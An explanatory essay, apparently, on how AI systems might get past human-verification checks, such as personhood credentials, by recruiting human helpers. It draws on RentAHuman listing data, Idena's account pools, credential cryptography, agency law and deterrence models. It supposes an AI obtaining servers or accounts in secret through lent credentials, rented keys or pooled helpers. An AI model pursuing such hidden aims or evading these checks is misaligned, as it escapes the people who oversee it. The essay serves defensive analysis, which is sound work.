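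In one study, participants ran a Turing test, questioning a partner to find out whether it was a machine. Some typed to the chatbot and others spoke to it through an echoborg. Speaking through a person made the chatbot seem more human-like but no more likely to pass. In another study, participants judged whether their partner's words came from a chatbot or from a person pretending to be one, and those who met an echoborg were more likely to think it was a person pretending. In the last, the researchers did not tell participants that a chatbot was involved. The vast majority of those who met an echoborg didn't notice anything robotic about the conversation, unlike those who typed.

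People who were on their guard could therefore still detect the program from what it said, but people with no reason for suspicion accepted the speaker's body as proof enough. These were laboratory conversations with a speaker who worked for the experimenters, so they don't show how well the method would work on someone like a bank clerk. But the chatbots of 2015 were poor at conversation. Current models make far fewer of the blunders that gave those chatbots away, so the interrogators' advantage has probably shrunk.

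A supervised check can prevent live dictation by taking away the earpiece. This doesn't help with Dana, who speaks in her own words about a server she does want to rent.

### AI agents that pay people

The best public evidence about people who work for AI systems comes from RentAHuman, the site where AI agents advertise errands. Its first jobs, in February 2026, were odd or trivial. According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, an AI called Symbient offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid them to hold it. Another listing paid $5 for photographs of things an AI would find "fascinating or confusing", and a third asked someone to collect a registered parcel from a post office. Workers far outnumbered jobs from the start. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported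 more than 81,000 registered workers and around 80 active agents.

For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), the independent researchers Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 listings that the site made public on 20 February. Many listings offered places for more than one worker.

| RentAHuman on 20 February 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered workers, according to the site | 539,000 |
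| Applications to the visible listings | 50,953 |
| Places for workers | 12,049 |
| Places filled | 295 |
| Listings marked as completed | 37 |
| Completed listings that had filled at least one place | 2 |

(One sentence in the paper gives 295 as the number of listings, but the paper's breakdown of that figure only makes sense for places.) About 2% of the places had a worker. A listing marked "completed" might not have involved a worker at all, since whoever posted it could close it without hiring anyone. One of the researchers tried a job following an Instagram page and sent a screenshot as proof, but nobody accepted his application or paid him.

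By the end of May the site had more listings, but it is still unclear how much work people did. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman. Two people coded each listing by hand, and a third settled disagreements. Removing advertisements and other listings that did not ask anyone to do anything left 779. Their owners had already cancelled 404 of these, though a cancellation does not necessarily mean that a worker failed.

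Almost half of the 779 listings (48.5%) called for action in the physical world. Workers often had to prove that they had done the job. A photo was required in 37% of listings, something that identified the worker in 31%, and the use or verification of an outside account in 24%. The last two requirements matter most here because the worker supplies a name or an account as well as labor. Mehta and Deshkumar classed 8 of their 303 listings as credential and account fraud, and 4 as attempts to hire somebody to stand in for another person.

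RentAHuman is also by far the largest market of its kind. YeckehZaare searched two others and found one listing on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans, then checked again in August and found no open listings on Human Pages and four on GoHireHumans.

### Who was behind the agents

RentAHuman advertises itself as a place where AI agents hire people, but there is little evidence that the goals are the agents' own. In February, people or programs had posted 67% of listings through the ordinary website. The other 33% came through channels meant for software, but Mehta and Deshkumar point out that a person can also use those channels, or may be supervising an agent that does. Their most suggestive examples were an account named "Cursor Agent", which posted parts of a larger task, and an agent named "Clawdia", which wanted an urgent delivery. They could not rule out a human operator behind either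 one.

The site's labels don't help much. Of the 779 listings in May, 676 had labels describing the requester as human and 72 had labels naming an agent or bot. Those 72 came from only 20 display names. The agent-labeled listings asked more often for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks (75%, against 55% of human-labeled listings), but YeckehZaare chose this comparison after seeing the data and treats it as a hypothesis. YeckehZaare also notes that the labels, which users or the platform assign, cannot show who designed a task or benefited from it.

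Other reports suggest that people are behind the tasks. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* found that in many cases humans still seemed to be setting up or testing them. RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, claims more than 787,000 profiles and suggests tasks that a shopkeeper might want done, such as putting a sign on a busy corner or finding out which of two designs people prefer. Rathbun, a notorious AI agent, also had a human operator, who stayed hidden. So most of the paid work on record is probably done for people, through an AI agent. None of the listings that these researchers examined is a confirmed case of an AI hiring someone for a goal of its own.

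Workers also could not tell from a listing whether an AI was employing them. In February, 300 of the 303 listings labeled the requester as human, including all 99 that came through software channels.

### Unwitting, paid and committed helpers

People can also help an AI without being hired. In a March 2026 essay that DiResta describes, *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*, the researcher Umang Bhatt observed that agents built to act for people had begun to hand tasks back to them, using them as sensors or to verify things that software can't see. In one of his examples, which needs no marketplace, an agent with access to its owner's inbox can work out which of her contacts is likely to reply fastest, though those contacts never agreed to let it study them.

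A colleague who answers an email from such an agent is an *unwitting* helper, because he thinks he is dealing with its owner. A *paid* helper does a job for money and may not know who wants it done. A *committed* helper, like Dana, knows she is acting for an AI and does so because she wants it to succeed. These three kinds of helper leave different evidence.

| | Unwitting | Paid | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|
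| Why she helps | She thinks the request comes from a person, or has some other purpose | Money | She wants the AI to get what it asked for |
| If someone tells her that an AI is behind it | She may well stop | She may carry on if the job looks harmless | She already knows |
| If a service asks why she is there | She usually tells it what she believes | She may mention the job, unless that would cost her the money | She may answer honestly or may protect the AI |
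| Evidence outside the check | The message that asked her | A listing, an application, a payment | Perhaps only her conversations with the AI |

An unwitting helper is the easiest to reach, since a plain warning may be enough. A bank relies on this when it tells customers about a current fraud before they make a transfer. A helper who doesn't know there is anything to hide will also answer questions differently from people acting for themselves, so the likelihood ratio can be well above 1.

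Paid helpers can sometimes be found through the listings that recruit them. If a public listing offers money to anyone who will rent a server and hand it over, a hosting company can look for new accounts that match it. This evidence comes from outside the check and can be much stronger than the 50-to-1 clue in the example. The low number of filled places in February suggests that there were few such cases to find, though the count would not include private arrangements. A shortage of willing workers does not seem to be what limits the market, since there were 168 applications for every listing at a median price of $25 a worker.

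The 539,000 registrations on RentAHuman do not show how many people would do what Dana does, because applying for a $25 job is very different from helping an AI with something that might turn out to be dangerous. Many who signed up were probably curious, and a paid worker can decline or report a job that looks wrong. Dana never registered there, applied for a job or received a payment.

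## What can be done about lent credentials and pooled helpers

Dana rents the server herself, but she could help the AI in two other ways. She could hand over her credential, either by copying the secret number off her phone or by leaving the phone unlocked where the AI's software can use it. Or she could keep the phone and hold it up to her face whenever the AI needs a proof.

These arrangements give the AI different amounts of freedom. An AI that has the credential can use it at any hour, as often as a hundred times an hour. An AI that relies on Dana to answer checks has to wait until she is awake, and she can refuse. If she carries out the act in person, she also sees more of what she is helping with. So a defence that only pushes helpers from lending credentials towards acting in person still helps, because each act then needs a person's agreement.

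### Making a secret costly to share

People often lose nothing by lending a password. Cryptographers have tried to change that by tying a secret to something its owner would hate to give away, which serves as collateral.

One early version was a defence against piracy. Someone who buys an encrypted film could post the short decryption key online for everyone to use. Dwork, Lotspiech and Naor (1996), in *Digital Signets*, proposed a scheme in which a buyer who wants to share must either reveal something sensitive, such as her credit card number, or send the whole decrypted film. They called this "self-enforcing" because it works without anyone having to catch her.

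In *Self-Delegation with Controlled Propagation*, Goldreich, Pfitzmann and Rivest consider a traveller who wants a temporary key on her laptop so that she can leave her main key at home. Their scheme lets her pass rights safely to another key of her own, but not to anybody else.

In 2001, Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, in *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation*, built collateral into a system similar to the one on Dana's phone. All of a user's credentials depend on one master secret, and that secret also unlocks other things she owns. In one version, which they call PKI-assured, the collateral comes from outside the system. (A public-key infrastructure, or PKI, certifies whose key is whose.) If Dana used the key to her bank account as collateral, enrolment would go like this:

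1. Dana gives the issuer the public key for her bank account, and the issuer checks a certificate showing that it is hers.
2. Her phone encrypts the matching private key so that only someone with her master secret can read it. The phone also proves, without revealing the key, that it has encrypted the right one.
3. The issuer publishes the encrypted key.

Strangers can't decrypt the published file, but if Dana gives someone her master secret, that person can look up the file, decrypt it and empty her account.

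Not everyone has such a valuable key, so Camenisch and Lysyanskaya added an all-or-nothing version that doesn't need one. Every organisation that gives Dana a credential publishes the secrets behind it, encrypted so that her master secret unlocks them. If she lends one credential, the borrower can use them all. The two versions can work together, and according to FIDIS, a European research network on digital identity, IBM's credential system idemix used both.

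Camenisch and Lysyanskaya also designed single-use credentials that punish anyone who uses one twice. When a phone shows such a credential, the service sends a random number *c* and the phone has to reply with

r = c × x + t

Here *x* is the master secret and *t* is another secret number, which stays the same for that credential. One reply does not reveal *x*, because *t* hides it, but two replies to different challenges do. If *x* is 5190 and *t* is 88,000, a challenge of 3 produces 103,570 and a challenge of 8 produces 129,520. The replies differ by 25,950 and the challenges differ by 5, and dividing the first difference by the second gives 5190. If Dana gave the AI a copy of a single-use credential and they both used it, anyone who compared the replies could take over all her credentials.

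Collateral deters people from lending a credential to someone they don't fully trust. Few people would sell one to a stranger for $30 if the sale also gave him access to their bank account. But Dana trusts the AI, and she may already have given it access to her bank account to pay her bills. Collateral also makes theft worse, since a thief who extracts the master secret from a stolen phone gets everything attached to it.

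The pirate could also send the film itself, and the equivalent for credentials is a bigger gap. A film is several gigabytes, so sending it to everyone is a nuisance, but a credential holder can keep her secret and send only the proof, which is a short message. She can answer checks on request all day without risking her collateral.

### Expiry dates and repeated checks

An issuer can also limit how long a lent credential is useful. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya showed how to build an expiry date into a credential. The holder's phone proves that the date falls within an acceptable range. This is one way to give credentials the short lifetimes that Adler and colleagues suggest.

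Suppose a credential expires every 14 days and renewing it requires a face or iris scan. A stranger who bought it would lose it within two weeks. But every honest user would have to renew 26 times a year, which would take more than four hours at ten minutes per renewal.

Scanning at home would be quicker, but the issuer then has to trust the phone. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes Worldcoin's proposed method, in which the phone recognises the user's face and proves cryptographically that it ran the right program. Worldcoin conceded in its white paper that either the program or the camera image might not be genuine.

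Ohlhaver and colleagues cite press reports from 2023 that sellers on Chinese social media were offering Worldcoin credentials, some of them from people in Cambodia and Kenya, and an allegation that the price was at one point $30. Regular face scans would make these credentials useless to buyers, who cannot supply the seller's face. They would not stop a seller who agrees to come back for every scan, and thousands of people seem to have made a similar arrangement in the network that Ohlhaver and colleagues studied.

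### Rented people in Idena

Idena is a blockchain that began in August 2019 with the aim of giving each person one account, one vote and one share of the rewards. Two of the study's three authors own Idena tokens, and one of those two founded the project, but the study's findings are unflattering to it.

Every one to three weeks, everyone with an Idena account had to prove they were human by solving six puzzles in the same two minutes. In each puzzle, they had to recognise which arrangement of some photos told a story. With so little time, hardly anyone could keep more than one account, although a few very quick people may have managed two or three. Bots failed to create fake accounts by solving the puzzles during the study period, which ended in May 2022, but today's AI models might do better.

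Idena also had a way to discourage people from selling accounts. It locked up 20% of everything an account earned as collateral, and anyone with the account's private key could withdraw this stake, which destroyed the account. A buyer could never be sure that the seller had not kept a copy of the key, so buying was a bad risk. Buterin proposed a similar deposit for online voting in 2019.

The stake seems to have worked, so people who wanted many accounts hired people instead. Groups of accounts began sending their earnings to a single address at the same time, which suggested that one party held all the keys in a group. Modified versions of Idena's app appeared that hid the private key from the person solving the puzzles. In December 2020 a Russian operator told the Idena team about having found more than 500 people who would take part, or find others to do so, for pay in their local currency.

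Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate that an account earned a median of $14 per round for perhaps 15 minutes' work, while the median hourly wage was about $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia. An operator could pay people well above the local wage and still keep most of the money.

In March 2021 the community decided to bring these pools into the open by letting accounts join them publicly. An operator could now run one computer for all the accounts in a pool without needing their keys. This made pools visible but also cheaper to run, because an operator with 100 accounts no longer needed 100 computers. Between June 2021 and May 2022 the share of accounts that belonged to no pool fell from 62% to 27%.

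Ohlhaver and colleagues examined by hand all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. They looked for accounts that acted simultaneously or one straight after another, and for earnings that went to the operator and stayed there. With minor exceptions, all 31 showed every sign that the operator held the members' keys. Transfers of money between pools showed that some had the same owner, so the 31 pools had only 23 separate operators.

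| Idena in May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The 23 operators | At least about 40% | About 48% |
| The 3 largest of them | About 19% | About 24% |

The true share may be higher, because the study left out 84 medium-sized pools with another 21.5% of accounts.

The evidence that operators had the keys is strong. Ohlhaver and colleagues also conclude that most members were "puppets" who did not know their keys or understand what they were for, but this is less certain. Someone might knowingly give up a key to avoid looking after it, and one operator claimed that some members who had learned how the system worked were coming back. Ohlhaver and colleagues reply that if members had freely chosen a service, some operators would have advertised and some customers would have complained, but they found no advertisements or complaints. Operators of about 14% of accounts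 had also openly said that they paid people to take part. An Egyptian operator shared a video frame of children taking part, though it is unclear whether they were paid or thought it was a game.

Whatever the members understood, the repeated checks worked as Idena's designers intended and found a live human every time. Ohlhaver and colleagues think that, in general, people trade accounts when protection is weak, and that once designers stop this trade, renting people becomes the next best option. One small network is weak evidence for that, but the reasoning is plausible. An AI could also do most of what the operators did, since finding people online, reminding them of an appointment and paying them do not require a body.

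This kind of pooling would be harder to detect in a personhood credential system. Ohlhaver and colleagues could trace it because Idena's ledger is public and operators, who faced no penalty, made little effort to hide. A service that sees only its own pseudonyms has no such record to trace.

### Renting out a key without giving it away

Collateral works only if lending the use of a key means lending the key itself, but modern hardware can separate the two. An *enclave* is a sealed area of a computer chip that runs a program even the computer's owner cannot inspect or alter. If an enclave creates Dana's key and keeps it, she can use the key only in ways the program allows.

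*Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) presents a wallet platform built to show that the usual assumption that one person controls each key is fragile. The owner of a key locked in such a wallet could in effect rent it out for voting while keeping control of her money. A helper could likewise let an AI use her credential at one hosting company and nowhere else. The AI would never have the master secret, so her bank account would be safe.

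As a countermeasure, *Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring people to prove that they have complete knowledge of a key, meaning that they can use it for any purpose they like. In the paper's example, Alice locks up her voting key so that it can sign only a ballot for Bob, and sells that guarantee to Mallory, who wants Bob to win. If the election demands this proof, Alice can't give it for the locked key, and any key she can give it for would let her vote for anybody, so her promise to Mallory is worth little.

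An ordinary proof of knowledge would not detect a key locked in a wallet that restricts its owner, because the locked key can still sign. *DAO Decentralization* (2023), which deals with vote-buying in organisations that run on blockchains, describes a proof that the whole private key either has been shown to an eavesdropper or could have been. A wallet that restricts its owner can't allow such a proof, because its restrictions would stop working once the key was out. In 2023, it seemed that the protected chips in mobile phones might soon make these proofs practical, depending on how cheaply a blockchain could check the phones' signatures.

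A proof of complete knowledge does not stop a helper who gives the AI a copy of her secret, since the AI can then use the secret for anything and pass the test itself. The proof shows that someone has full access to the key, but not that the right person does. Ohlhaver and colleagues make the same point about Idena, whose operators had full access to the keys.

Complete-knowledge proofs also conflict with the common and sensible practice of locking a key inside a phone so that nobody, including the owner, can copy it. They require that the key can leave the chip, which makes it easier to steal and to give away. This risk is easiest to justify when the proof is combined with collateral, because a helper would then have to lend the whole secret or nothing, and lending the whole secret could mean losing the collateral.

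### Credentials that only look real

A similar problem arises in electronic voting when a bully or vote-buyer demands a voter's credential. In 2005 Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson proposed letting the voter make up fake credentials that look the same as her real one, and hand over a fake instead. The system accepts votes cast with fakes but silently drops them before the count. The counting computers first shuffle the encrypted votes, then test each one against the encrypted list of real credentials, so nobody can tell whose votes they dropped.

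TRIP, a more recent scheme by Louis-Henri Merino, Bryan Ford and colleagues, issues the credentials in person. The voter goes alone into a booth, where a machine prints a real credential and any fakes she wants. They differ in the order of the steps. For the real one, the machine prints the first part of a proof, she gives it a random number from an envelope of her choice, and it prints the rest. For a fake, she gives it the number first, and a machine that has the number in advance can build a convincing proof of something false. The papers look alike, and only the voter knows which one was printed in the right order.

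This protects a reluctant voter well. She gives the bully a fake, lets him vote with it, and later votes as she likes with the real one. It also lowers the price of votes. If a buyer expects four out of five sellers to hand over fakes, a credential that would otherwise be worth $10 to him is worth only $2.

An eager helper hands over the real credential. The AI might not be able to confirm this, but it doesn't need to if the helper wants the plan to succeed. Dana has no reason to cheat, and the AI has months of conversation to judge her by.

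Fake credentials also work only where the result stays hidden. One missing vote does not show up in an election total, but an AI using a fake credential at a hosting company would know within a minute whether it got a server. A review site could quietly discard reviews from fake credentials until somebody checked the page from another account. Still, fakes might help some people whom an AI threatens rather than persuades.

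### How the defences compare

| Defence | Helper hands over the credential | Helper answers checks on request | Helper acts in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral | Deters her, unless she trusts the borrower | No effect | No effect |
| Short expiry and repeated scans | End the loan at the next scan, unless she comes back | Make her turn up more often | No effect |
| Complete-knowledge proof | Makes her lend the whole secret or nothing | No effect | No effect |
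| Fake credentials | Protect a reluctant helper, but do not stop an eager one | Protect a reluctant helper, but do not stop an eager one | Little use, since a reluctant helper could tell the clerk |
| Cap on accounts per person | Limits the number of accounts | Limits the number of accounts | Limits the number of accounts, but not what she does with one |

Caps have some effect in every column because they do not depend on how or why a person is helping. Services simply count.

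### What a cap can limit

With *h* helpers, *i* issuers that a service accepts and *c* accounts allowed per credential, the largest number of accounts that an AI's helpers can open at that service is

h × i × c

With 200 helpers, three issuers and one account per credential, the maximum is 200 × 3 × 1 = 600 accounts. The AI reaches it only if every helper has a credential from every issuer. If half of them had a credential from only one issuer, the total would be 400. The limit also assumes that each issuer gives each person only one credential.

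The same formula shows how many helpers an AI would need for a given purpose.

| Purpose | Accounts needed | Helpers needed (three issuers, one account each) |
|---|---|---|
| Rent one server | 1 | 1 |
| Post 30 flattering reviews of a restaurant | 30 | 10 |
| Cast 600 votes in an online poll | 600 | 200 |
| Open 100,000 accounts to spread a story | 100,000 | 33,334 |

Without a cap, one person with a script could attempt all of these. With the cap, the largest would require a small town's worth of people, and some of them would probably reveal it. Caps are therefore most useful against bulk abuse. They are less useful in small polls, because 600 votes are 0.06% of a million but 60% of a poll with 1,000 voters.

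A cap on accounts doesn't limit how much each account does, so a site would need to limit activity as well. If each of the 600 accounts posted one review a week, they would post 31,200 a year. Allowing three accounts per credential for privacy would raise the maximum from 600 accounts to 1,800.

The Idena case is a reason not to assume that *h* will be small. One Indonesian operator gathered more than 1,400 accounts within a year, which must have taken hundreds of people even if some of them managed two or three accounts.

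For votes, though, Idena went beyond counting people. After March 2021 it gave each pool a single vote, however many accounts the pool contained. By May 2022 pools with more than 15 accounts held about 61% of accounts but only 2.4% of the votes. Accounts outside any pool had about 89% of the votes, which let them change the rules to make pooling less attractive. Ohlhaver and colleagues would extend the idea by giving more weight to proposals that win support from groups that usually disagree. They think trying to stamp out collusion would be a mistake, because telling good cooperation from bad would require total surveillance.

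Discounting linked accounts depends on knowing which accounts are linked. Idena's operators declared their pools because it saved them money, but an AI's helpers would have no similar reason to declare their links. Discounting also suits only collective decisions, in which a service can count ten linked votes as one.

A landlord, by contrast, lets a flat to one tenant, and a courier needs one signature. An AI with 200 helpers could ask one to sign a lease, another to open a bank account and a third to collect a parcel, sending each helper to a different business. Each business would see one customer with one account, well within its cap.

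## Making the human answer for the act

A landlord may not be able to tell that his new tenant is one of an AI's 200 helpers, but he can still hold her to the lease. Courts have long had rules for people who act on behalf of others. Those rules also apply to Dana and her server, although the judges who developed them assumed that both parties would be people.

### "I was acting for an AI"

Lawyers call this field agency law, and the standard summary of the American rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as the relationship that arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another person, the agent, will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent consents. Dana's arrangement comes close to this, since the AI asked her to act for it, she agreed, and she follows its instructions.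 It falls short because the definition requires the principal to be a person.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) quotes a Restatement comment that a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". Under the comment, programs are, "at present", instruments of the people who use them. Kolt notes that "at present" leaves room for change, and that the Restatement cites only one article for its position, although other scholars had already argued the opposite.

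Most of that argument is about software as an agent, which is Ruth's situation when she sends a program to rent a server. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) advise against applying agency law directly to software and prefer to treat that law as a list of harms that engineers should prevent by technical means. Dana's case depends on whether an AI can be a principal, which is a greater obstacle because a principal must be able to take on rights and debts. Under the Restatement, the capacity of a principal that is not an individual human depends on the law that applies to it. Company law gives companies that capacity, but no law does the same for an AI. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction.

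Legally, then, Dana has no principal. Someone who signs for a nonexistent principal is generally personally liable on the contract, unless the parties agreed otherwise. The New York Appellate Division explained this rule in *Metro Kitchenworks Sales, LLC v Continental Cabinets, LLC* (2006), where three men had signed an agreement on behalf of a company that did not yet exist. One of them formed the company four years later, and the court let it sue on the old agreement, since a company can adopt a contract that others made for it. An AI cannot become a legal person in this way, so Dana would remain bound by the contract.

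She might reply that the AI exists and lacks only the legal capacity to make contracts. Under the common-law rule that a Washington court described in *Equipto Div. Aurora Equipment Co. v. Yarmouth*, a person who signs for a principal without capacity may be liable if she misrepresented its capacity, or if she knew or should have known that it had none. Dana knows that she is dealing with an AI, so this argument would probably not help her.

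If she says nothing about the AI, the natural comparison is the rules on *undisclosed principals*. H2O's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025), part of an open law casebook, explains that an agent who hides that she is acting for someone is liable as if she were a party to the contract. This is fair to the other side, who thought they were dealing with her. The table shows who owes the rent when Ruth rents a server for her brother, with his permission, and when Dana rents one for the AI.

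| What the hosting company hears | Ruth rents for her brother | Dana rents for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the server is for | Her brother, and usually not Ruth | Dana |
| That it is for someone else, but not whom | Her brother, and usually Ruth | Dana |
| Nothing | Her brother and Ruth | Dana |

Once the company finds out that Ruth kept quiet about her brother, it has two people it can sue, Ruth and her brother, but in Dana's case it can only ever sue Dana. Since programs count as instruments of their users, a court might also treat the AI as Dana's tool. The judgment would then describe Dana as having used an AI to get a server, when in fact the AI got the server through her.

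Her story would still be worth following up, because if somebody else runs the AI, as Rathbun's operator ran Rathbun, that person may be the real principal, and the middle column would apply.

These rules determine who owes rent on the server. If someone uses it to attack a hospital, the hospital has no contract with Dana and would have to show that she meant the harm or should have foreseen it. That could be difficult because, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), an AI given a broad goal can produce an unlawful instruction that nobody wrote, reviewed or could have predicted.

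### Laws against blaming the machine

Legislators have mostly worried about people who use an AI and then disown what it did. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) describes an older statute under which a contract made by software can be valid if the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Judges must decide when an action is attributable, and a defendant could argue that the software acted on its own.

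California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. AI Humanist, a newsletter that follows AI legislation, reported in early 2026 that lawmakers in Ohio, Missouri and Washington were considering bills to declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from legal personhood. The Ohio bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants to stop people from saying "it wasn't me, the AI did it". *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford white paper that reaches a similar result without new legislation, by arguing that an AI's autonomy should not in itself create a gap in responsibility.

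None of this changes much for Dana, because she rented the server herself. She could say that the AI asked her to, but courts do not accept that defence even when the request comes from a human. In England, Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot companion that he planned to kill the Queen, and it encouraged him. Police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, and he later received a nine-year sentence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts that the judge found the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. A human who had written those messages could probably have been convicted as an accessory, but the chatbot could not, so only Chail faced a criminal penalty.

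### Making the AI answerable

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, proposes giving certain AIs a limited legal status so that courts can sanction the AI when no responsible human can be found. The Ohio bill would forbid this. The researchers do not think the proposal requires any view on whether an AI is conscious. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an AI could have the duty to pay damages without the right to vote.

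Their model is maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner sits in another country behind several shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. The law could similarly require an AI to register before it does business. Registration would give it a legal address and a title to operate that a court could take away. For AIs with known owners, they suggest compulsory capital or insurance, modelled on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave's business and that limited the owner's liability.

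They consider simply requiring a human sponsor for every AI and find it insufficient. A sponsor may die while the AI keeps running, hide behind a shell company, or argue that he could not have foreseen what the AI did. They also accept that a sanctioned AI could copy itself and apply for new papers, so a register would have to trace each AI to its predecessors.

This would help with AIs that want to operate openly. If the AI in Dana's case were registered and insured for €50,000, she could name it when she rented the server, and the company could claim from somebody besides her. An AI that wanted a server in secret would have no reason to register, because Dana can rent one without mentioning the AI. The paper addresses part of this danger. It warns that a market in credentials proving humanness would mainly help AIs evade sanctions, and it proposes making such credentials impossible to transfer.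 That would not stop Dana from renting a server for an AI, because she can do so without transferring hers.

### Putting the question in writing

A service can at least make hiding the AI riskier by having the customer sign a *declaration of whom one acts for*, which states who the account is for. This differs from Andrieu's attestation of legal accountability, which establishes who is legally liable. The company adds Dana's answer to the data that her phone signs when she opens the account, so she cannot later deny having given it.

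Customers have no general duty to tell a shop whom they are buying for, so her silence is rarely an offence if no declaration is required. A declaration makes her either tell the truth or tell a lie that others may be able to prove. A prosecutor would need evidence that her answer was false and that she knew it, which a saved conversation with the AI could supply, but would not have to show that she intended harm. The declaration could also help the company cancel the contract. Under another rule in the Restatement, the other party can cancel if an agent falsely denies acting for anyone and knows that the other party would not have dealt with the real principal. A court might extend that rule to an AI, and a company could write it into its terms.

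American gun dealers already do something similar. A buyer has to state on a federal form that he is not acquiring the gun for somebody else. In 2009 Bruce Abramski, a former police officer, signed the form and bought a pistol for his uncle, who had sent him a cheque for $400. His uncle was legally allowed to own a gun, but the Supreme Court upheld Abramski's conviction by five votes to four in 2014 because he had lied about whom he was buying for. Agents found the evidence by chance while investigating him for another crime.

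A lie to a hosting company would not automatically be a crime in the same way. Legislators would have to make it one, or the company could set a contractual penalty. The question's wording also matters. If it were "Did an AI suggest this purchase?", Ruth would have to say yes because she asked a chatbot to recommend a hosting company. If it were "Is this for your personal use?", Dana could say yes because she is personally running the server. American courts do not treat a literally true but misleading answer as perjury. A better question would cover both control and purpose: "Will an AI decide what this server is used for, other than to carry out a task that you gave it?" Ruth could honestly answer no, but Dana could not.

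### What happened when governments asked

Two kinds of register already require people to say whom they act for. *Beneficial ownership* rules require a company to name the people who really own or control it. In 2016 Britain became one of the first countries to publish such a register. When the campaign group Global Witness analysed it in 2018, more than 300,000 companies claimed to have no such owner, and about 4,000 listed owners were under two years old. The register also listed five people as controlling more than 6,000 companies between them, which suggests that those five were fronts.

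Britain also secured its first conviction for filing false company information that year. Kevin Brewer had registered a company in the name of the business secretary, Vince Cable, to show how easy it was, and then told officials about it. He had to pay more than £12,000. Since November 2025 Britain has required directors and owners to verify their identity, which should stop people from registering companies in the names of babies or unwitting politicians, but will not stop a front who verifies her own identity and then lies about whose company it is.

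The United States passed its own company ownership law in 2021. From January 2024, companies had to report their owners to the Treasury, with fines and up to two years in prison for wilful violations. The Treasury expected about 32 million companies to file, but roughly a third had done so by early December 2024, a few weeks before the deadline for existing companies. Court challenges had left many owners unsure whether they had to file. The law stayed on the books, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, leaving only about 12,000 foreign companies to report.

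Since 1938 the Foreign Agents Registration Act has required people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal, such as lobbying, to register with the Justice Department. Its definition of an agent is broader than the Restatement's because it includes people who act at a principal's "request", so a person could qualify without being paid or controlled. If the law listed AIs among possible principals, it would come close to covering Dana.

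Enforcement has been limited. The department's inspector general found in 2016 that it had brought seven criminal cases under the act in the fifty years from 1966, and that more than half of the new registrations he checked were late. Registrations rose sharply after prosecutors charged Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, in 2017. But in 2019 a jury acquitted Greg Craig, a former White House counsel, of misleading the department about his work for Ukraine. In February 2025 the attorney general told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage.

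The Manafort effect suggests that even a few visible cases can make people file. But the people who responded were mostly lawyers and lobbyists who wanted to stay in business and had clients, contracts and payments that investigators could trace. Dana has none of these. A register of people who act for AIs would probably work for firms but do little about private helpers.

### When a penalty deters

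The economist Gary Becker set out the usual model of deterrence in 1968. A person who weighs costs and benefits will refrain from an offence if

p × F > G

Here *p* is the probability that someone catches and punishes her, *F* is the penalty, and *G* is her gain. The smallest probability that deters her is therefore *G* / *F*. Suppose the penalty for a false declaration is €5,000.

| Helper | What helping is worth to her | Penalty as she feels it | Probability needed to deter her |
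|---|---|---|---|
| Paid, with savings | €25 | €5,000 | 0.5% |
| Paid, with savings, but the case takes years | €25 | €1,250 | 2% |
| Paid, with almost no money | €25 | €100 | 25% |
| Committed | €10,000 | €5,000 | None is high enough |

The second helper cares only a quarter as much about a penalty several years away. The third can never pay more than she has, which economists call the *judgment-proof problem*. Prison would solve it, but few people would want to jail someone over a €25 errand. Research on crime also suggests that people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the size of the penalty.

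Even 0.5% may be hard to reach. The US Government Accountability Office looked at about 112,000 gun purchases that the FBI's background check blocked in 2017, many of them presumably after the buyer gave a false answer on the form. The authorities already had the buyers' names and signed forms, but federal prosecutors had brought only 12 cases by the following summer. That is about 0.01%, and at that rate the expected cost of a €5,000 penalty is about 50 cents.

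Dana is in the last row. She would pay €5,000 if the AI needed it, so fining her is unlikely to work. But she also wants the server to keep running, so she would have a reason not to lie if the company could discover a false declaration within a week and shut the server down. For committed helpers, a quick shutdown is therefore a better deterrent than a large fine.

When the harm is irreversible, deterring most people is not enough. Suppose 99% of people would refuse to help, and an AI asks 200 people chosen at random. The probability that at least one of them agrees is

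1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

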